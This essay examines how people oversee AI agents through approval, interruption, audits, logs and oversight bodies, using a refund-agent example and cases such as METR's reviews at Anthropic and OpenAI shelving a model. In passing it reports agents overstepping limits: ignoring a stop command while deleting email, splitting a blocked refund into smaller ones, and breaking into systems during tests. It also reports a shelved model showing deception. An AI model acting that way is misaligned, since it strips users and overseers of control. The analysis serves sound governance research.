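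An experiment can test in advance whether a human in the loop will stop a wrong action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or refused each action separately let through 96 of 238 of these excessive actions, or 40%.

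These reviewers stopped most of the overreach, so people don't approve everything without looking. But they still missed a lot, given that they had only 18 requests to consider. Approval fatigue probably explains little of this, because they had little time to get tired. Some may have forgotten exactly what they had asked for, or thought the extra action was helpful.

Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules beforehand. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deleting things and spending money. Although they could have chosen "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, usually by approving them by hand. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that the rules caused the extra approvals.

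The workplace can also encourage a reviewer to approve. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. If the supervisor refuses a payment, she has to write a note and perhaps deal with an angry customer, whereas if she approves it, she can move on and probably nobody will ever ask her about it.

An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. For example, someone planning a large fraudulent claim might first fill the supervisor's queue with hundreds of small, genuine-looking ones.

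### Interrupting in time

Perhaps people should watch an agent and step in when necessary, instead of approving each action. Some Claude Code users already work this way, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have had around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

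Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". That is plausible, given how people respond to repeated prompts.

The figures are weaker evidence that monitoring works. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized in its report on the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic didn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. It also sells the product and has a commercial interest in rules that don't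 require constant approval.

Software is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people can test code before they release it. A bank transfer can't be tested first. The supervisor also has to be watching at the right moment, and people often aren't. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

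The stop command also has to work. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. She had noticed the problem, understood it and decided to intervene, but her instruction was only a message to the agent and could not block its actions.

Refusing one action may not be enough either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission. If the supervisor blocks a $4,000 refund, the agent might still complete the task by issuing eight refunds of $500. She needs to be able to stop the task as well as the payment.

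### Giving reviewers a job they can do

No supervisor can inspect 10,000 refunds, but she doesn't have to be the only person looking. The radiologist, system designer and compliance officer in Gaube and colleagues' hospital example work in three different layers of oversight. At the retailer the layers might look like this:

- In **real-time oversight**, the supervisor stops or corrects a particular refund before it causes harm.
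- In **systemic oversight**, an analyst studies a week of decisions, finds that the agent keeps refusing claims that mention descaling, and has the developer fix it.
- In **compliance oversight**, a compliance officer compares complaints with consumer law and can require the retailer to change the agent.

The analyst's work protects next week's customers, but it comes too late for those whose claims the agent has already refused. The people at each layer also need to communicate. If the supervisor sees two strange refusals about kettles, for example, she needs someone to report them to.

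Gaube and colleagues also list five preconditions for successful oversight, which overlap with the conditions for blaming an operator fairly. The right information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and be able and willing to intervene. A feasible intervention must also exist. A retailer could check each of these preconditions before it launches the agent.

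The researchers applied a template based on their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, using it revealed that two people shared the job of overseeing the system, so each might leave a problem to the other. The researchers tested whether the template was practical but did not measure whether it prevented harm.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi offer more specific proposals, in six groups. The right-hand column applies them to the refund agent.

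| Group | Proposal | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | The supervisor chooses "pay" or "refuse" before the agent's decision appears |
| Decision design | Save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and group related actions | Software checks that amounts match receipts; refusals for misuse arrive as a batch |
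| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them | Ten invented claims with deliberate mistakes go into each day's queue |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | The supervisor handles claims by hand one morning a week |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | She reviews for an hour, then answers the phones |
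| Role design | Reviewers don't benefit from approving, and no target rewards speed | Her bonus doesn't depend on the length of the queue |

Planted errors seem the most valuable of these because they can show whether a high approval rate reflects a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. If the supervisor catches only 80 of 200 planted errors in a month, she probably misses many real ones too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may misuse the data in performance reviews. A supervisor who fears for her job might also learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

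The proposals in the first row are expensive. Asking the supervisor to form her own view of every claim would again require 42 people. People may also resist them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They answer that explanations help only a reviewer who is still reading them critically, and the results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support this.

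A third objection is that better AI will make human review unnecessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. Even if they are right, that isn't a reason for a person to check everything. As an agent improves, its mistakes become rarer and harder to spot, and a reviewer's own errors make up a larger share of the total. This strengthens the case for choosing carefully what she reviews.

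Reviewers can also edit an action instead of only approving or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Amazon's *Bedrock Agents* can return control to a person, who changes the details of an action before it goes ahead. The refund supervisor could then correct $4,000 to $40 without refusing the customer's claim.

Suppose the retailer adopts the cheaper proposals and uses software to pick the 240 most suspicious decisions each day, including 25 of the 50 mistakes. The supervisor has two minutes for each case, and about one in ten is a mistake, instead of one in 200. If she does as well as the people in Yan's experiment who judged each action separately, she will stop about 15 mistakes. That is far better than the one she might come across in a random sample, but 35 wrong decisions still reach customers every day.

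## What can an audit establish after the event?

An auditor who visits the retailer in March can't stop the wrong refund decisions that the supervisor missed in January. But she can look at three months of decisions together, without the pressure of someone waiting for her approval. How much an audit can establish depends heavily on what records the retailer kept and how much of them the auditor can read.

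### Management, performance and incidents

People use the word "audit" for at least three kinds of work:

- In a **management audit**, the auditor checks whether an organisation has sensible procedures and follows them. At the retailer, she would find out whether the committee set a maximum refund, how the supervisor was trained, and where complaints go.
- In a **performance audit**, she tests what the system does, for example by deciding a sample of refund claims again and counting the agent's mistakes.
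- In an **incident audit**, she reconstructs a single event, such as the $4,000 payment. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash was an incident audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a brief one on the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

A good result in one of these doesn't imply a good result in the others. A retailer can have faultless paperwork and an agent that refuses every claim mentioning descaling. An agent can be right 99.5% of the time in a company where nobody knows who may switch it off. An investigator can fully explain the $4,000 payment without noticing six more like it.

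### From scope to remedy

Whatever its type, an audit goes through roughly the same steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. **Scope.** The auditor and the retailer agree on what she will examine. If they choose "all refunds paid since January", she will never see the refused kettle claim, because the agent paid nothing.
2. **Criteria.** She needs a standard to compare the decisions with. "Refunds should be fair" is too vague, because two auditors could apply it and disagree. "The agent pays every claim that consumer law supports" is something she can test.
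3. **Access.** She needs the records, and perhaps also the system itself and the people who run it.
4. **Evidence.** She reads cases, interviews staff and runs tests, keeping enough detail for someone else to check her work.
5. **Finding.** She compares the evidence with the criteria and states how sure she is.
6. **Remedy.** Somebody repays the customers and fixes the agent, and ideally the auditor returns to see whether the fix worked.

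Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, propose turning laws and good practice into rules that an auditor can mark as met or not met. Their model is financial auditing, where shared accounting principles let investors trust the accounts of companies they know little about. The approach should work well for a rule such as "the retailer keeps logs for six months", but it works less well for "the agent treats ambiguous messages reasonably", which is the rule the kettle customer needs.

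### What the log has to contain

Falco and colleagues want autonomous systems to carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder, adapted to each industry. A medical device, for example, might record every keypress with the time and its sensor readings. They add that investigators need witnesses and physical evidence too, and that reports of near misses help improve safety.

For the $4,000 refund, an entry reading "refund issued, 14:32" proves that the payment happened but not on whose authority. To trace it to a person or an organisation, the auditor needs more:

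| What the log should hold | What the auditor can work out from it |
|---|---|
| The customer's message and the receipt, as the agent received them | Whether the receipt was for $40 |
| The versions of the model, its instructions and the returns policy | Whether someone changed one of them shortly before the payment |
| The permission the agent used, who granted it, and its limits | Whether anybody had authorised a payment of $4,000 |
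| Each message between programs or people, and the earlier messages it relied on | Where the extra zeros came in |
| What the supervisor's screen displayed and what she did | Whether she had a fair chance to stop the payment |
| Whether the money left the account, and when | Whether the agent's command had any effect |

An auditor can easily overlook the permission under which an agent acted. If the agent works through an employee's login, the payment system may record the employee's name, and the auditor could blame someone who had no part in the payment. Giving the agent a separate identity, linked to the committee's decision about its limits, would avoid this.

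The auditor also has to know that nobody has edited the log. The retailer usually holds the log and may have the most to lose from what it contains.

### Calculating who caused the harm

*Audita*, the system proposed by Du and Chen, combines a log that is hard to alter with a method for working out who caused an incident. They designed it for fleets of AI-directed robots, but the refund agent can also serve as an example.

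Suppose one program reads receipts, another decides claims, and a third sends payments. Each program and the supervisor sign their messages with cryptographic keys. Each message also lists the earlier messages that prompted it and its intended effect. At regular intervals, the recorder computes a short code from all the messages so far and gives copies to the parties. If the retailer later changes or deletes one of those messages, a code recomputed from the altered record will not match the parties' copies.

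After an incident, someone defines the bad outcome, such as "the refund exceeds the price on the receipt". The software follows the citations backwards from that outcome and discards any command that never took effect. It then reruns the events with the remaining messages changed to see whether the outcome still happens.

Each cause gets a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (number of messages in the cause + number of other messages held fixed in the test)

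If correcting one misread receipt would have prevented the overpayment, the program that misread it scores 1. If two programs each ordered the payment and either order would have been enough, each scores ½, because preventing the payment would have required removing both orders. Failing to act can also be a cause, so the supervisor might score 1 as well if she had a duty to hold payments above $500 and didn't. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame.

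A high score doesn't make someone culpable. Audita reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as a court might in a negligence case. If the supervisor ignored a payment that the bank then rejected for other reasons, she breached her duty, but her breach didn't change the outcome.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language-model agents that solved arithmetic problems and sometimes got them wrong. A language model asked to read the log and name the culprit had an average error of 0.589 on their measure of responsibility. Audita had an average error of 0.159 without access to the right answers. Du and Chen also simulated robot incidents based on 42 real accident reports. Nobody was at fault in 300 of these simulations, and Audita assigned no blame in any of them. The language models named a culprit in all 300, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer.

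But Audita is of limited help with the kettle claim. Du and Chen prove that when an agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake, no test based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every harmful mistake. Audita would report that the refund agent caused the refusal and breached no duty. That seems correct, but it doesn't close the responsibility gap.

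The method has other limits. It doesn't cover conversations outside the recorded channel. An exact rerun requires the same model under the same conditions, so a retailer that rents its model from a supplier may get only a statistical answer. All the tests were simulations, so it is not yet known how well the method works on a real company's systems.

### How many decisions should the auditor read?

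In a performance audit, the auditor first has to find the mistakes, unlike an investigator who already has a particular payment to examine.

The refund agent gets 0.5% of its decisions wrong, which comes to 50 mistakes a day. If the auditor reads 200 randomly chosen cases, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. She could easily spend a day on this, find no mistakes, and write a clean report.

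To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, she needs enough cases to bring the chance of missing them all down to 5%. For an error rate *p*, that number is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p*. At two minutes per case, the work grows quickly as the error gets rarer:

| How often the error occurs | Cases needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 decisions | 598 | 20 hours |
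| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 hours |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every mistake she reads. If she recognises only half, she needs 1,197 cases instead of 598. Measuring the error rate takes many more cases than finding one mistake. To estimate a rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, she would need about 19,000.

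Rare errors can do the most harm. In a benefits agency, one might leave a family homeless. Suppose that, on top of its ordinary mistakes, the retailer's agent pays out $4,000 instead of $40 once in every 10,000 decisions. This costs the retailer $3,960 a day, almost twice as much as the other 50 mistakes combined. An auditor who reads 598 random cases has about a 6% chance of seeing one of these errors.

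So the auditor shouldn't rely on random cases alone. A simple program can compare every payment with its receipt and find all the $4,000 refunds in minutes. She can also read every complaint, or send the agent invented claims with known answers. These methods are much more efficient than reading random cases, but they find only problems that somebody thought to look for. Nobody would have searched for the word "descaled" before the first customer complained about it, which is a good reason to keep reading some cases at random.

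### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires performance audits of automated tools that screen job candidates. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

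The auditor calculates an **impact ratio** for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

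For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright, Briana Vecchione and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study couldn't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit report were breaking the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools. Others may have decided that theirs didn't count, since the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city interpreted this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters weigh a tool's score with other factors can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't check that decision.

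The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a management audit that judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

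The department also handled complaints poorly. Better handling might not have helped much, because a candidate is unlikely to complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned. The employers who most need an audit are the ones who can avoid it by not disclosing their tools. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

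### METR at Anthropic

New York's auditors can publish a ratio that anyone can understand. METR spent part of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that is much harder to measure. If a company's models help build their successors, its systems may improve faster than anyone can check them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data. They compared Anthropic's recent progress with an earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025. On tasks with a clear specification, they concluded, the company's models were probably getting better at roughly double the earlier rate, but they said that 1.3 or 3 times that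 rate wouldn't have surprised them.

The published evidence is not strong enough on its own to support this conclusion. A composite of benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR had stronger evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

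Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research could add to the danger METR was there to assess. But a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and readers can't separate the two motives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

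METR's access let it find something that no outsider could have. Brinsa reports that Anthropic published a risk report in August which described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. METR read the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public report couldn't have known whether the figure was nearer 1.2 or 1.97.

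The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

An earlier review, METR (2026), found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence either way. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it. Auditors need to be able to say that a claim is probably true even though the company hasn't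 shown it.

### Who pays, who chooses the criteria, and who must act

In New York City, the employer or the company that sells the tool hires the auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to build the tool or have a financial interest in either company, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. Financial auditing has the same weakness. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, was earning about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. Falco and colleagues treat Enron as an exception to an otherwise trusted system, but the case still illustrates the risk of auditors depending on their clients for income.

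METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

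The company can also influence an audit through its control of the text:

- In September 2026, for an evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit.
- On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.
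- Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, Anthropic gives up the veto and may redact only within narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms appear in Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article that quotes the announcement.

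The last set of terms is the best for readers. The November assessment still gave Anthropic the wider right to redact anything that wasn't public.

Who chooses the criteria may matter even more than who pays the auditor. Du and Chen reran their analysis on the same facts with a different list of duties, and the finding of culpability reversed in about 70% of cases. Anthropic itself wrote the threshold that METR applied to Anthropic. A retailer that writes its own criteria could ask the auditor to check only that the agent answers every customer within a minute, and the agent would pass even if it refused valid claims.

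Somebody then has to act on the findings. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad ratio, and METR can't order Anthropic to change its plans. Falco and colleagues propose a national oversight board for each industry to rule on disputed findings, and expect insurers to charge less to companies that pass. At the retailer, the findings go to the committee of senior managers, who may not welcome them.

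### Do audits lend credibility that nobody has earned?

Critics call it "audit washing" when a company uses an audit to look trustworthy without becoming so. A shopper who sees "independently audited" on the retailer's website won't know that the auditor read 200 cases and had a 37% chance of missing every error. She may trust the agent more than if there had been no audit, and be less likely to argue if it refuses her claim.

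Gyges makes this charge against METR, arguing that it lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check, and that presenting it as one looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has acknowledged some of its limits, saying after its first review of this kind, in 2025, that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer who was trying to game them.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its most critical work. An evaluator that only lent Anthropic its name would hardly have reported that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold, or told readers how much evidence was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold looked to have been crossed. The point about authority still holds, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Mowshowitz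 wants Congress to demand the unredacted report, which would give the evidence to people Anthropic can't refuse.

Tests of commercial face-analysis programs suggest that audits can change companies' behaviour. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ could tell the sex of people in photographs, and named the companies when they published the results. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The companies weren't chosen at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, but the publicity probably contributed.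 No one had hired the auditors, and they didn't need permission to test products already on sale.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative in a trial with 473 factories. For some of them, the regulator assigned an auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

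The quality of a refund decision is harder to measure than smoke. The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But a consumer regulator could copy the design fairly easily by collecting a fee from every large retailer that uses a refund agent, assigning the auditors itself, and having a second auditor read some of the same cases. An auditor who knew her work might be repeated would have good reason to read 598 cases instead of 200.

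## What can an oversight body decide, and what can it not reach?

An auditor can tell the retailer's committee of senior managers that the refund agent keeps refusing valid claims, but the managers decide what to do about it. They could suspend the agent, lower the amount it may refund, make an employee confirm every refusal, or change nothing.

Oversight bodies supervise a system or its owner but don't operate the system, and some have far more power than others. The table sorts them into five kinds, although many bodies combine features of several.

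| Kind of body | Who appoints it | What information it can demand | Can it veto or halt? | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory ethics board | The company | Whatever the company agrees to share | No | The company |
| Company safety committee | Executives or the board of directors | Internal test results, usually as staff present them | Sometimes, though executives may have the last word | Whoever appointed it |
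| Board of directors | Usually the shareholders | Any of the company's records | Yes | Shareholders, and sometimes a court |
| Quasi-judicial panel, which decides individual cases much as a court does | A company, a trust or a government | The file on each case, and answers to its questions | It can reverse single decisions | The charter or law that created it |
| Statutory regulator | A government | Whatever the law allows, with penalties for withholding it | Often | The legislature and the courts |

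The retailer's safety committee can switch the agent off, which many company safety committees can't do. But its members work for the retailer, which saves money when the agent refuses a claim.

### Axon's advisers

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

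In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones that could be stationed in schools. This went far beyond the trial the board had rejected, and nine members resigned.

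Axon paused the project the day before the resignations became public, after several days of criticism. The members' objections may have contributed to the pause, but their vote hadn't prevented the announcement. Advisers' strongest option is to resign publicly, which they can do only once.

Even when a company accepts advice, it may later stop following it. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list.

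### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Software makes many of these decisions. Meta chose the board's first leaders. It funds the board through a trust so that it can't simply stop paying if it dislikes a ruling. Meta must comply with the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer but may reject.

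The board hears very few cases. In 2023 users submitted almost 400,000 appeals and the board issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. If every customer who got a wrong decision from the refund agent appealed, a panel that heard the same share of appeals would decide two or three cases a year.

The board reversed Meta's original decision in about 90% of its 2023 cases. It picks difficult or important cases, so this figure doesn't show how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. But even a few cases can affect many others through the recommendations that come with them. By December 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and it reported that Meta had acted on about three-quarters of them.

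The board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Meta can also change its rules while the board is deciding cases under them. In January 2025 Meta loosened its policy on hateful conduct and cut back automated enforcement, and the board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily.

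A public tribunal's rulings can have equally little effect on later cases. Australian officials, for example, kept using the Robodebt scheme's method of calculating debts after tribunal members had rejected it.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

Axon's advisers had no veto, and Meta's board rules on posts after the company has acted. OpenAI made its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use the model, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

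Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, that committee and the full board can delay a release until their safety concerns are addressed. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024.

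If OpenAI followed this procedure, its executives made the decision, probably on the advisory group's recommendation. If the executives had decided to release the model, the board's committee could have intervened. But OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own, without publicly crediting any of these groups, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes it to the company. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision, but that doesn't establish that she made it.

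It's also uncertain how closely the 2025 procedure applied. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was still using the Preparedness Framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed an earlier Astra model in the highest category for hacking ability. But GPT-6.1's reported problem was its behaviour rather than its capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, covers deception and unauthorised action but describes most of its levels for these risks as exploratory. Outsiders therefore can't check what "the bar" was or how far the model fell short.

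A forum needs to know whom to question. If OpenAI's next model passes and then causes harm, a court might want to ask why it passed when GPT-6.1 didn't. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a 2025 article, reported that the company had not named the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who are all staff. Under the first version of the framework, the chief executive appointed them for a year at a time, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

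The OpenAI board's committee is more independent. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member but left in 2024. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's power to halt releases part of the agreements that allowed the company to restructure. But the committee learns about a model's safety tests from briefings by the company's leaders, so it might not find out if they left something out.

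None of these bodies could protect the public just by blocking a launch. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of an internal test. Beaumont reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models a week before shelving GPT-6.1, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. To prevent such incidents, a committee has to control testing and training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1, accepts this in part, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning continues.

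### What directors have to know

A board of directors can halt almost anything its company does, but it may meet only a few times a year. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make some effort to find out what the company is doing between meetings. The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients.

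The Delaware Supreme Court restated the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Carelessness isn't enough, because shareholders who sue must prove bad faith. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

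Shareholders have had more success since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned a listeria outbreak that killed three people and was caused by ice cream made by Blue Bell. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

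A 2021 case about Boeing involved something closer to an autonomous system. Software on the 737 MAX had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, contributing to two crashes that killed 346 people. The judge allowed a claim that Boeing's directors had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it, and ignored the warning from the first crash. The parties settled for $237.5 million.

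For a company that mainly sells AI agents, the safety of those agents is probably "mission critical" too. Its directors would be wise to schedule regular reports on incidents, let safety staff contact them without going through the chief executive, and minute their own questions. Refunds are less central to the retailer's business, but its directors would still be taking a risk if they learned that the agent was breaking consumer law thousands of times a month and did nothing.

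Directors' duty of oversight has been less useful where the company broke no law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a huge cyberattack, partly because the shareholders hadn't shown that the company had violated any law. Directors who approve a reckless but lawful AI agent might escape liability in the same way. As laws such as the EU's AI Act add duties, directors will have more possible violations to watch for.

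The standard is also easy to meet with poor reporting. A quarterly slide showing that the agent is right 99.5% of the time might satisfy a court that the directors had a reporting system, even if the slide contained no information about kettles. Even a successful case doesn't help the customer, because shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and any money normally goes to the company.

### Approval by the public

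Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model but that governments, rather than companies, should decide whether such models are safe enough to release. A company loses money by waiting, and some users promised to switch to a competitor when OpenAI announced the delay. Even if OpenAI keeps making good decisions, another company may not.

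The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models, but it can't stop a release when it finds a problem. Jackson cites the institute's report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, supports stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. But an evaluation is weaker than a licence, because the company can still release a model that does badly.

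Some regulators can halt a system that is already running. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits for Cruise's whole fleet 22 days later. The department had relied on Cruise for evidence, and it accused the company of initially withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise denied this.

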